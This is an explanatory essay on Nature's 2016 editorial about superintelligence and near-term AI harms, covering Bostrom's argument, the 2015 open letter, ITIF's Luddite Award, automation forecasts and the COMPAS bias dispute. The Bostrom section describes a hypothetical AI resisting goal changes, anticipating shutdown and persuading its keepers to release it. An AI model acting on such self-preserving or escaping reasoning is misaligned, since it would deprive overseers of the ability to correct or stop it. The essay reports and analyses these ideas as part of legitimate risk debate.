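# Nature's editorials on superintelligence and near-term AI risks before 2023

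## The public argument about superintelligence, 2014 to 2016

*Nature* is a weekly scientific journal, first published in London in 1869, that prints research papers from across the sciences alongside news and opinion. Its editorials are unsigned and state the journal's own view. In April 2016 it ran an editorial called "Anticipating artificial intelligence", about the fear that machines might escape human control and about more immediate harms. In 2023 another editorial argued against talk of an AI doomsday.

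A *Nature* editorial is not binding, but it carries weight in science policy because the journal is read by working scientists, the agencies that fund them, and the officials who advise governments on science. These readers pay attention to the editors' opinions because a paper in *Nature* can make a researcher's career. The editorials are also unsigned, which puts the whole journal's reputation behind them. They are still the judgement of a few editors, published without polling scientists or the refereeing a research paper would get.

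When Nature's editors joined the public argument about superintelligence in 2016, it was about two years old. A superintelligence is a machine that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task, and the argument was over whether building one would create an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some computer scientists thought the question premature and cared more about near-term harms, meaning those from AI systems that exist or are close to use. These harms include job loss, biased decisions, surveillance and autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision.

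### Bostrom's argument

Much of the debate goes back to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which came out in Britain in July 2014. Bostrom, a philosopher, directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

Bostrom starts from a machine that can do AI research. The mathematician I. J. Good had seen the consequence in 1965, as the reviewer for Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?* recalls: once intelligence goes into improving intelligence, the process feeds on itself. Bostrom expressed this as a ratio, which Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, explains for readers of the journal *Futures*:

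growth in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it. Human engineers supply most of the effort at first. After what Bostrom calls the crossover point, the machine supplies most of it, so the effort increases as the machine improves. If recalcitrance stays constant while effort rises in proportion to ability, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance rises as fast as effort, progress continues at a constant rate. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate transition was a serious possibility, though he did not exclude a slow one. In a fast transition, the leading project might get far enough ahead to impose its goals on everybody else. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) calls this claim the "first mover thesis".

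In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) had already argued that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Philosophers call this the orthogonality thesis. Brundage illustrates it with an agent as clever as Einstein that wants only to count blades of grass. The instrumental convergence thesis adds that agents with very different final goals would still find the same sub-goals useful, among them staying in operation, keeping their goals unchanged and acquiring resources. Together, these theses imply that a machine could be dangerous without malice. In a September 2014 interview, *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, Bostrom (2014) gave the example of a superintelligence that wants as many paperclips as possible. It might eliminate people because they could switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and because it might have a use for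 the atoms in their bodies.

The same sub-goals would make mistakes hard to fix afterwards. A machine pursuing its present goals has a reason to resist anyone who tries to change them, and one much cleverer than its makers would foresee an attempt to switch it off. Confining it and letting it only answer questions would not obviously help, since it could persuade its keepers to release it. Reason's reviewer wrote that developers would have "only one chance to give the AI the right values". Getting those values right in advance is also hard. The reviewer added that a machine told to maximise human pleasure might fill vats with dopamine circuits.

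Bostrom did not predict when superintelligence would arrive. In a survey of AI experts, the median view was that there was a 50 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence by mid-century, and Bostrom stressed in the interview that the uncertainty was wide on either side. Bostrom called the question of whether people should stop building AI "somewhat idle", because there was no prospect of their doing so. According to Reason's reviewer, the book nevertheless favoured slow progress towards superintelligence over fast progress.

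The better objections concerned the speed of self-improvement, and Brundage collects several. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a name for many separate mental skills that can't all be improved in one place, so one project was unlikely to get far ahead of the rest of the world. Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, found surprisingly little evidence that more effort, measured by funding, reliably brings faster technological progress. Yoshua Bengio, a leading machine learning researcher, suspected that AI might one day hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity, which in Bostrom's ratio means steeply rising recalcitrance. If any of them is right, there would be more time to notice errors and more rivals to keep a runaway system in check. But these objections don't address the claim about goals, and Bostrom needed a fast transition only to be likely enough to justify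 working on the problem beforehand. Brundage reads the book that way too, and criticizes newspaper writers who thought the limits of AI in 2015 refuted it.

### Hawking and Musk

Most people encountered the argument through two famous people, and in a much shorter form. In May 2014, before Bostrom's book came out, the Cambridge physicist Stephen Hawking and three co-authors wrote in *Stephen Hawking*, an article in The Independent, that creating AI would be "the biggest event in human history" and "might also be the last, unless we learn how to avoid the risks". Moss (2014), who announced the article on the website of Cambridge's philosophy faculty, names the co-authors as the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and describes the article as a call for more research.

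The most widely repeated remark came from Stephen Hawking in a BBC interview on 2 December 2014. According to Silicon Republic's *Stephen Hawking* (2014), the BBC had asked about the software he used to communicate, which contained a basic form of AI. Hawking answered that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", because it would redesign itself ever faster while slow biological evolution held people back. In the same answer he praised the primitive AI already in use, as Space Daily's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) reports. The broadcast quotation contained Bostrom's first step, that a machine could outpace humanity, but omitted his second. Such a machine would end humanity only if its goals conflicted with human survival, and the quotation gave no reason to expect that conflict.

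Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, was blunter. In August 2014 he recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", a line quoted in The New Yorker's profile of Bostrom, *The Philosopher of Doomsday*. That autumn Musk guessed that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat", in a recording that the World Science Festival later used in a programme, and compared developing it to "summoning the demon". These remarks were conclusions without supporting arguments, and anyone who knew the debate only from them could reasonably have taken it for science fiction.

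### The open letter of January 2015

Meanwhile the researchers were trying to sound calmer. In the first days of January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit that Tegmark had helped to found, hosted about 70 of them at a closed conference on AI safety in San Juan, Puerto Rico. An open letter followed on 11 January. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice with that date from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), reports over 70 initial signatories.

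The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) says that AI might help to end disease and poverty, and that people should study how to gain the benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". It recommends more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, and sums up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It does not propose a halt, a slowdown or a new law. A longer accompanying paper lists topics for study, including self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy, lost jobs and the possible loss of control over a superintelligence.

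The open letter's requests were modest enough that people who disagreed about much else could sign it. The signers included Bostrom, Hawking and Musk, the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, the machine-learning researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Bengio, and Oren Etzioni, who thought that one-sided press coverage was maligning the field. Tom Dietterich, president of the main American association of AI researchers, also signed, although in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion* (2015) he called the picture of a runaway chain reaction "not an accurate depiction of the risks of AI". By the time the association's magazine printed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that winter, nearly 7,000 people had signed the letter. That number is good evidence that AI researchers considered safety a respectable subject, though it is poor evidence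 that they agreed with Bostrom.

Reporters mostly missed the difference. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) criticized CNET and the BBC for headlines that turned a "pretty bloodless affair" into a call to save humanity from machines. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the institute, told the magazine she was alarmed that coverage focused almost entirely on superintelligence. After Musk announced a $10 million gift for safety research, which the institute would distribute as grants, Popular Science added a note admitting that it had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence. According to Brundage, $1.5 million of the money was to go to a centre led by Bostrom.

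### The Luddite Award

The sharpest attack came from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that campaigns for policies friendly to new technology. Each year it gave the worst anti-technology idea a mock prize called the Luddite Award, after the English workers who smashed textile machines in the early nineteenth century. On 21 December 2015, ITIF (2015) published ten nominees, in no particular order, and invited the public to vote. The list began with "alarmists" who "tout an artificial intelligence apocalypse". It also included campaigners for a ban on "killer robots", thousands of whom had signed a separate open letter that July.

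ITIF (2016) announced on 19 January that the alarmists had won with 27 per cent of the vote. That is a clear lead in a field of ten, but nearly three in four voters thought something else was worse, and the voters had all chosen to take part in a think tank's poll. Some of the coverage added confusion, including *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* (Bolton, 2016), which counted the signatories of the July weapons letter among the winners, although ITIF had listed the two causes separately.

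Robert Atkinson, ITIF's president, conceded at once that neither Musk nor Hawking was a Luddite, and called them "pioneers of science and technology". The complaint was about the effects of what they said. Doomsday scenarios frighten politicians and the public, Atkinson argued, and frightened people withdraw support for research, so society loses the productivity, jobs and higher wages that AI could bring. Atkinson had no quarrel with safety research as such. At a panel that ITIF held in June 2015, which ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015) summarises, Atkinson agreed that work on safety precautions should already be under way, and warned only that harping on catastrophe could dry up funds or set off a backlash. Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group devoted to the problem that Bostrom described, sat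 on the same panel. "The call to action is not, 'Stop doing AI,'" Soares said there, according to FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?*

Russell and Tegmark (2015), both plainly covered by the nomination, answered it within three days in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*. They pointed out that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, founders of computer science and control theory, had also worried about superhuman machines, so the label fitted them too if it fitted Musk and Gates. They denied wanting to slow AI down. Their main argument was that the hardest safety questions may take decades to answer, so it is prudent to start decades before anyone needs the answers, even if superintelligence is as far off as ITIF believed. They also disputed the prediction about funding. Investment in AI had reached record levels in the two years since the alarm began, and OpenAI,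 a research organisation that Musk had just helped to launch, had commitments of a billion dollars.

Russell and Tegmark had the stronger argument about funding. Rising investment does not prove that the warnings did not reduce funding, since investment might have risen faster without them. But Atkinson was the one predicting a loss, and the award announcement included no example of a grant or programme that anyone had cut.

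Others objected to the prize itself. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards* (25 February 2016) shared some of ITIF's impatience with exaggerated fears, such as those about genetically modified food, but called the label a dishonest way to cut off debate and argued that the honest response to a mistaken worry is to show the mistake. It also disputed the premise that innovation is good in itself, asking whether supporters of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty were Luddites too. WBUR's *Blinded By The Shiny New Thing* (14 April 2016) found it odd that the award went to a man whose company had just made progress in reusing rockets. *Nature* responded to the award in its editorial that same month.

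### Three positions

People in this debate often talked past each other because they were answering different questions. Bostrom, Russell, Tegmark and Hawking held that the fear of superintelligence was sound. Their position rested more on high stakes and long lead times than on any forecast. To refute it, a critic would have to show that superintelligence is out of reach, that controlling it will be easy, or that work on control can safely wait.

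ITIF held that fear of superintelligence harms progress. This claim is about the effects of discussing the danger, so it could be true even if Bostrom were right about the machines. Atkinson told CNET that raising safety was "not inappropriate" but objected to a tone that "scares people", a remark that ITIF (2016) reproduced on its own site. ITIF did not soften its position later. In *EU Policymakers Should Ignore AI Concern Trolls* (2020), it accused the Future of Life Institute of disguising opposition to AI as legitimate concern.

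Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had helped to write the open letter, argued most clearly for the third position, that people feared the wrong risks. He told Popular Science that the press seized on superintelligence when "it's not that big of a worry for us". He was more concerned about software that pursues a goal in a way its makers did not expect, such as a mortgage lender's system that digs so far into an applicant's data that it breaks privacy law. Selman doubted that more computing power would lead to explosive growth in ability, because the difficulty of many problems grows exponentially with their size. He thought superintelligence was still worth studying, but only by "a few people".

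A stronger version of Selman's view is the distraction argument, which holds that attention to existential risk from AI draws attention or resources away from near-term harms. ITIF also complained of distraction, but it wanted people to focus on the benefits of AI. Its list of Luddites for 2015 included both campaigners against autonomous weapons and states that had limited automatic licence-plate readers, so it offered no support to people worried about weapons or surveillance. The open letter had treated distant and near risks as parts of one research programme, and Bostrom's argument doesn't require anyone to neglect the mortgage software. Whether the two compete in practice depends on how much money and attention is available, which neither side had measured in 2016.

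## What the 2016 editorial argued

This account relies on other writers' reports of the editorial. The fullest is by Xavier Symons (2016), in *Artificial concerns?*, an item on the bioethics news site BioEdge dated 30 April 2016, the week the editorial came out. (BioEdge's page now shows a date in August 2025, but a blog that reposted the item kept the original date.) Symons quotes three passages, first on machines that escape human control, then on surveillance, then on jobs, though they may appear in a different order in the editorial.

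### The reply to ITIF

The editorial responded to the Luddite Award, which ITIF had given to AI "alarmists" in January. According to Symons, the editors defended the "legitimate concerns" of Musk and Hawking and criticized ITIF for "fanciful futurism". That criticism is a little odd, since ITIF had accused the other side of taking its ideas from science fiction. The editors may have meant ITIF's rosy picture of what AI would bring, but the quotation is too short to be sure.

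Calling a concern legitimate answers the charge that merely raising it does harm, but a legitimate concern can still be mistaken. Calling it legitimate also doesn't address ITIF's prediction that frightened politicians would withdraw support for research. Russell and Tegmark had already disputed that prediction with investment figures, in a reply that called their position "not Luddism, but common sense". Nothing Symons quotes adds to their case, so readers who believed ITIF in January had no new reason to change their minds in April.

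### The extreme scenario

The editors described machines that outperform people "across the board", improve themselves until nobody can control them, and have interests that may differ from ours. They called this an extreme scenario that "cannot be discounted".

The short description includes the step that Hawking's BBC remark left out, the possible conflict between the machine's goals and ours, but gives no reason to expect one. Bostrom had offered a reason in his two theses about goals, but Symons's report does not mention him, and it is unclear whether the editors were thinking of his book.

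"Cannot be discounted" is a weak claim and therefore easy to defend. It rules out only a zero or negligible probability, so it fits a one in ten chance of disaster and might fit one in a hundred thousand. Even Atkinson, ITIF's president, could almost have accepted it. Two months later, in *"It's Going to Kill Us!" and Other Myths*, Atkinson (2016) listed the extermination of humanity as the last of five myths about AI, but wrote only that advances in computing were "highly unlikely" to produce a machine with humanity's intellectual capacity. Atkinson's reasons were that chips were improving more slowly and that progress outside deep learning was modest, but later progress has made that forecast hard to defend. Atkinson also argued that people would keep control of any such machine, because nobody would build one unless it was largely safe. This argument doesn't address the scenario the editors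 described, in which the machine keeps changing after people have built it.

One side thought the disaster highly unlikely and the other thought it impossible to rule out, so both could have been right. They needed to argue about how to treat a small probability of something terrible, but the passages in Symons's report contain neither an estimate of that probability nor a rule for dealing with it.

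The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price (2024) later proposed such a rule in *Big bang, low bar*, which criticizes *Nature*'s 2023 editorial: the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. If one measures a risk by its expected loss (probability multiplied by damage), a disaster a thousand times worse deserves the same attention at a thousandth of the probability. Price takes commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI that could threaten humanity. Under that standard, "cannot be discounted" would be a reason to act unless the probability were extraordinarily small.

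The obvious objection, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, is that the rule would let anyone block anything by describing a large enough catastrophe. Price answers that decision-makers have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm, and that the probabilities claimed for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This seems a fair answer, but it depends on having expert estimates, and saying only that something can't be ruled out doesn't provide them.

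Others writing at about the same time did say how they weighed the extreme case. In *Rise of Concerns about AI*, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) told their fellow computer scientists to keep studying the loss of control over machines even if they judged the risks "to be very small and far in the future". "More importantly", they wanted intensive work on five nearer problems: bugs, cyberattacks, systems that follow instructions too literally, awkward handovers between people and machines, and the effects of automation on jobs and wealth. They gave no numbers for this ranking, but said they would change their advice if research showed that the risk of losing control was significant. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017), a paper on teaching ethics to AI students, describes the "singularity", the point at which self-improving machines would leave people behind, as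 less probable than the other problems it covers but with extremely high stakes. Under Price's rule, this description does not settle which problems should take priority.

### From the extreme case to surveillance and jobs

Next, the editors observed that the extreme scenario gets most of the popular attention, and called it misleading to "dismiss all concerns as worried about this". They were claiming only that some concerns about AI are about other things, not that most are. An argument against runaway machines doesn't address those other concerns.

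That is a good reply to the award announcement, in which ITIF attacked doomsday scenarios and then called for faster AI development in general. It is less effective against ITIF's wider position, because by June Atkinson was arguing separately against fears about jobs, lost skills, privacy and bias.

The remark about popular attention is only part of the distraction argument, which also claims that this attention is drawn away from near-term harms. Symons quotes nothing that makes this second claim. He also quotes no guidance for governments or funding agencies on how to divide their effort between superintelligence and near-term risks.

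The editors based their warning about surveillance on a precedent. Few people had foreseen that the internet would open the way to mass and often indiscriminate surveillance by intelligence agencies and the police. AI could make such surveillance more common and more powerful, threatening privacy and the right to dissent. The precedent suggests that waiting for harms to become obvious is a poor policy. But it also counts against the editors' own list of harms, because if hardly anyone saw the last big harm coming, the worst harm from AI may be one that nobody was discussing in 2016. The precedent is therefore better support for research into possible harms than for any particular forecast.

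Atkinson thought that AI would make almost no difference here. Organizations already collected and analysed huge amounts of data without it, and if Americans didn't want government agencies to gather certain information, Congress could forbid it and the courts could enforce the ban. I think he is right that the law matters a great deal, but legislators can't forbid a practice in time if they don't know about it, and the editors had picked a case that few people knew about.

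A disagreement about timing underlies this. Atkinson wanted governments to address risks "if and when they arise", and opposed the precautionary principle. The best-known version of that principle, in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, is that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) quote this version in *Reply to Boudry*, in a dispute over how close AI is to evolving out of control. The title "Anticipating artificial intelligence" suggests that *Nature*'s editors leaned towards precaution, though nothing in Symons's report shows that they endorsed the principle.

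The editors wrote that many experts worried that AI and robots were about to replace repetitive but skilled work. They described permanent mass unemployment, and inequality that hits hardest along lines of class, race and gender, as "perhaps all too real". Symons cut some words between these two statements, which may have included an argument linking them. An argument is needed because a machine can take over a job without leaving anybody permanently out of work. In Atkinson's account, automation lowers costs, which lowers prices or raises wages, and people spend the difference in ways that create jobs elsewhere. For unemployment to be permanent, machines would have to take the new jobs as well, or the displaced workers would have to be unable to do them. Inequality can grow even while nearly everyone has a job, for example through the widening gap between output per person and the median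 wage that Dietterich and Horvitz pointed to.

Symons quotes nothing from the editorial about biased decisions or autonomous weapons, though it may still have covered them. He mentions that universities were losing young talent to companies, but without quotation marks, so the point may be his own.

### Near-term and long-term

It is natural to file the escape of machines under long-term risks, and surveillance and unemployment under near-term ones. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that these labels run together four different things:

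- capabilities, or how advanced the AI in question is
- impacts, or how far into the future its effects on society reach
- certainty, or how well people understand the problem
- extremity, or how large the damage could be

All four are matters of degree, and they don't always go together. People who assume they do end up arguing past each other. Prunkl and Whittlestone give an example from September 2016, when Etzioni argued against Bostrom by using a survey to show that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out in reply that Bostrom had never said it was coming soon. The two sides actually disagreed about how important and how feasible it was to work on the problem already.

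The paper does not discuss *Nature*'s editorial, but its analysis fits the editorial well. "Extreme" describes the size of the damage, "cannot be discounted" describes certainty, and "outperform humans across the board" describes capabilities. Machines escaping control, unlike mass surveillance, happen to rank high on all four of the paper's dimensions: the technology is advanced, the effects reach far into the future, the evidence is uncertain and the damage is enormous.

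In terms of capabilities, surveillance is plainly a near-term risk because it needs nothing like superintelligence. By 2015, as Dietterich and Horvitz noted, ordinary phones could recognize speech, and software could identify people in photographs.

The impacts of AI surveillance are spread over a long period. A police force that identifies everyone at a demonstration does harm that same day, but Prunkl and Whittlestone also ask what happens in the long run as AI that relies on large amounts of data changes what people expect about privacy. The effects could outlast the software, because a generation that has never had much privacy may not ask for it back, and a government that can spot opposition early may become very hard to remove.

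Some claims about surveillance are also more certain than others. It is well established that agencies carry out mass surveillance, and in 2016 it was a safe guess that AI would help them do more of it. The claims that AI surveillance would permanently change how people think about privacy, or keep a regime in power for generations, are speculative in much the same way as claims about superintelligence.

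The damage ranges from a wrongful arrest to the loss of political freedom in a country. A permanent worldwide tyranny would count as an existential risk even without extinction, and it would not require a machine with goals of its own.

So "near-term" describes the technology behind surveillance but little else about it. The label fits permanent mass unemployment even less well, because machines that could also take the replacement jobs would have to be far more capable than any that existed in 2016. Some faults occur at every level of capability. Dietterich and Horvitz imagine a self-driving car that is told to reach the airport as quickly as possible and drives at 125 miles an hour. They point out that many stories about out-of-control superintelligence are variations on the same mistake.

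Sorting risks in this way doesn't rank them. As Prunkl and Whittlestone acknowledge, priorities also depend on moral questions, such as whether people alive today have a stronger claim than future generations, and on whether anyone can do useful work on a problem yet. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng doubted that anyone could yet do useful work on the risks of advanced AI, and compared worrying about them to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Answering these questions would have made the editorial longer and more contentious. The division was enough to show that ITIF had mocked only some of the concerns.

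### How others read the editorial

Symons called the editorial "strident" and presented it as a defence of Musk and Hawking. An online encyclopedia's article on existential risk from AI instead includes it in a history of warnings that runs from an 1863 essay by the novelist Samuel Butler into 2026, and that also covers Bostrom's book and the 2015 open letter. The article quotes only the editorial's sentence about machines that improve themselves beyond human control.

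The encyclopedia and Symons both quote the editorial accurately. But the encyclopedia stops just before the editors call the scenario extreme and turn to other concerns, so its readers will probably conclude that *Nature* had taken Bostrom's side. Symons includes that part and the passages on surveillance and jobs. The problem is that Symons uses them to defend Musk and Hawking, whom ITIF had mocked for talking about an apocalypse. On that subject, the editors conceded only that nobody could rule it out. Most of what Symons quotes is about harms that the two men's famous remarks didn't mention. It works better as a defence of the open letter both men had signed, which covered near and distant risks.

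A third writer could make the editorial look like an early statement of the distraction argument by quoting only the remark about popular attention and the lines on unemployment. All of these readings are possible because the editors acknowledged the extreme scenario without saying how much weight to give it.

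## Jobs, bias and weapons: the evidence behind the near-term concerns

### Jobs

In April 2016, *Nature*'s editors called permanent mass unemployment "perhaps all too real". The best-known estimate at the time came from *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), which estimated that 47 per cent of American employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. A few weeks after the editorial, *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) put the American share at 9 per cent. Symons does not report what evidence the editors relied on.

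Frey and Osborne started from a US government database that describes 903 occupations, which they reduced to 702 by merging similar ones and dropping those without data. Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, they picked the 70 occupations they were most confident about and labelled each as fully automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model to reproduce those labels from nine ratings of each occupation, such as how much originality, persuasion or manual dexterity it needs. The model gave all 702 occupations a probability of automation. Frey and Osborne classed any occupation above 70 per cent as high risk, along with everyone working in it.

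The model was good at reproducing marks that the researchers had held back from it. This shows that they had judged the occupations consistently, but not that they had judged them correctly, because most of the occupations had not yet been automated. Frey and Osborne acknowledged that they didn't try to predict how many jobs would actually disappear, which depends on wages, regulation and public resistance, or count the new jobs that automation might create.

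Arntz and colleagues objected that machines take over tasks, and that people with the same job title often do different tasks. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98 per cent chance of automation, but only 24 per cent of these clerks work with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople the chance was 92 per cent, and only 4 per cent of them work that way. Arntz and colleagues therefore used a survey in which individual American workers described their own tasks, and estimated how Frey and Osborne's probabilities varied with those tasks, which gave each worker a separate probability. Most of the extreme values moved towards the middle, and only 9 per cent of American workers stayed above 70 per cent. The average across 21 countries was also 9 per cent, with 6 per cent in Korea and 12 per cent in Austria.

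So the two studies differ little on what machines can do, since the second uses probabilities from the first. If the 70 original marks were wrong, both estimates are wrong.

Some of the gap may also be a statistical artefact. A regression's predictions vary less than the data used to fit it, so fewer of them will exceed a high fixed threshold. Arntz and colleagues attribute the clustering in the middle to the variety of tasks within occupations, but imperfect prediction would produce some of it anyway. The threshold also separates workers whose predicted risks are similar, since a worker at 65 per cent is not much safer than one at 75.

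A job may disappear even if one of its tasks is hard to automate. If software does most of the work of ten bookkeepers, their employer might keep three of them to talk to clients. Arntz and colleagues thought other effects would outweigh this one: firms adopt technology slowly, workers switch to other tasks, and new technology creates demand for labour. They concluded that automation was unlikely to destroy large numbers of jobs, and worried more about inequality.

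Both studies expected people with little education to suffer most. Frey and Osborne rated most management, science, education and media jobs as low risk, because they thought machines would struggle with creativity and social skill for another decade or two. They also listed conversation in plain text as a hard problem. That part of the forecast now looks wrong, and in 2026 the pressure seems to be on office jobs.

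*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports on a November 2026 study by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and the non-profit RAISE US. The researchers projected the growth of American white-collar employment between 2005 and 2019 forward to the present, which gives about 33.4 million jobs. The actual number is about 31.9 million, or 1.5 million fewer. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say that employers aren't laying these workers off: "They're not being hired in the first place." In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 per cent below its average for 2021 to 2026, while in the wider economy it barely changed.

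This is weak evidence about AI in particular. The researchers name two other possible causes, higher interest rates and the reversal of the pandemic hiring boom. The boom also affects the figure for entry-level postings, because the researchers compare it with an average that includes the boom years. The timing also casts doubt on AI as the cause, since ChatGPT was five months old in April 2023 and few employers can have reorganised their offices around it by then. In June, Axios (2026) reported on two papers that attribute much of young workers' trouble to remote work, with any effect of AI being additional.

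The size of the gap depends on what the present is compared with. Levanon, Burning Glass's own chief economist, has written of twice as many missing jobs. *Three Million Missing Jobs* argues that the right comparison is with an economy in which generative AI never arrived. I agree, but a trend from before 2020 doesn't provide that comparison, because it describes an economy that also had no pandemic and no rise in interest rates.

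RAISE US also has a stake in the subject. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that the group started with more than $500 million to help workers adapt to AI, and that its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. The group exists because its founders expect AI to disrupt work, though this doesn't make the numbers wrong.

The rest of the labour market shows little sign of mass unemployment. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) pointed out in June that the most threatened jobs are a small share of the total. Guastella's *What's the truth about the blue-collar job 'boom'?* (2026) describes another Burning Glass analysis, suggesting that people without a degree may have their best job market in years. The studies of 2013 and 2016 predicted nearly the opposite.

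It may not last. The consultants Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in *Workforce in motion*, expect more than 70 per cent of declining employment to be in the lowest-paid two-fifths of jobs. They estimate that about 11 million American workers (range 6 to 16 million) may have to change occupation, although the economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. Only about one in seven of these workers could move with little or no retraining. This matters for the editors' word "permanent", because new jobs don't help workers who lack the skills to do them.

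The editors' remark about "repetitive but skilled" work has proved more accurate than the one about unemployment. Ten years later, there are signs of trouble in that kind of work, mostly for people trying to enter it, but it is still unclear how much of the trouble comes from AI.

### Bias

*Nature* addressed biased software on 21 September 2016 in the editorial *More accountability for big-data algorithms*. According to its summary line, which a law professor shared with a mailing list, "algorithm designers must make data sources and profiles public" to avoid bias and improve transparency.

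A prominent case had already emerged in May, when the American non-profit newsroom ProPublica published an audit of COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* explains that American courts were using such scores to help decide who could go free, from the setting of bail onward.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reviews earlier evidence on racial bias in these scores, which was thin and mixed. A 2006 study of 532 men on a work-release programme found that another score wrongly rated 42.7 per cent of the African Americans as high risk, against 27.7 per cent of the white men. A 2016 study of about 34,000 federal offenders found higher average scores for black offenders on a third tool, but concluded that bias did not explain the difference. For many tools, only the developers had checked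 the predictions.

ProPublica got its data from Broward County in Florida, through a public records request. Its reporters matched the scores of people awaiting trial with later criminal records, and counted anyone who went back to jail for a new offence within two years as a reoffender. They treated scores from 5 to 10 as "higher risk". For black and white defendants, the results were:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
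|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |

The false positive rate, the share of people who did not reoffend but had a higher-risk score among all those who did not reoffend, was 45 per cent for black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23 per cent for white defendants (349 of 1,488). Among those who did reoffend, 48 per cent of white defendants had a low score, against 28 per cent of black defendants. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against black people.

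The company behind COMPAS, then called Northpointe and now equivant, rejected this. Its *Response to ProPublica* says the reporters' chosen statistics ignore the two groups' different reoffending rates. The company preferred to look at what a judge can infer from a score. Among defendants with a higher-risk score, 63 per cent of black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants reoffended. The label therefore meant roughly the same for both groups, and if anything was slightly lenient towards black defendants.

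Both sides had their arithmetic right. They were using two definitions of fairness, and a score can't generally satisfy both. The company's definition is close to what statisticians call calibration, which means that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whatever their race. ProPublica's is equal error rates. To see the conflict, call the share of a group that reoffends *p*, the share of its higher-risk labels that turn out to be right *v*, and the share of its reoffenders that the score misses *m*. The score catches *p*(1 − *m*) of the group. For every correct label there are (1 − *v*) ÷ *v* wrong ones, and the wrong ones all fall on the 1 − *p* who do not reoffend. Therefore:

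false positive rate = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) ÷ *v*] × (1 − *m*)

A calibrated score needs the same *v* for both groups, and equal error rates need the same *m* and the same false positive rate. But if *v* and *m* are the same for both groups, the false positive rate depends only on *p*, so it must differ between them if *p* does. In the Broward data, *p* was 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white ones.

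Suppose a new score flags 70 per cent of reoffenders in both groups as higher risk, and 60 per cent of its higher-risk labels are right in both. Among 1,000 black defendants, about 514 reoffend and the score flags 360 of them. It must then also flag 240 people who do not reoffend, which is 49 per cent of the other 486. Among 1,000 white defendants, it flags 276 of the 394 who reoffend and 184 of the 606 who do not, which is 30 per cent. This gap arises even though the score treats nobody differently because of race. It disappears only if the two groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect, and COMPAS was far from perfect. Given one person who reoffended and one who did not, it ranked them correctly about 64 per cent of the time.

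A court could close the gap by setting a higher cut-off for black defendants, but then the same score would have different consequences for two people because of their race, which many people would also consider unfair. The choice depends on whether the judge's question or the defendant's seems more important. A judge wants to know how likely a defendant is to reoffend. A defendant who won't reoffend wants to know the chance of being kept in jail anyway, and in Broward County a misleading score was more likely to affect that chance if the defendant was black.

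The arithmetic does not show that COMPAS is fair either. It takes *p* as given, and ProPublica could measure only who went back to jail, not who committed a crime. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same behaviour, the gap between 51 and 39 per cent partly reflects policing, and a score that predicts it accurately passes the bias on. ProPublica quotes researchers who had raised this possibility about another score in 2013.

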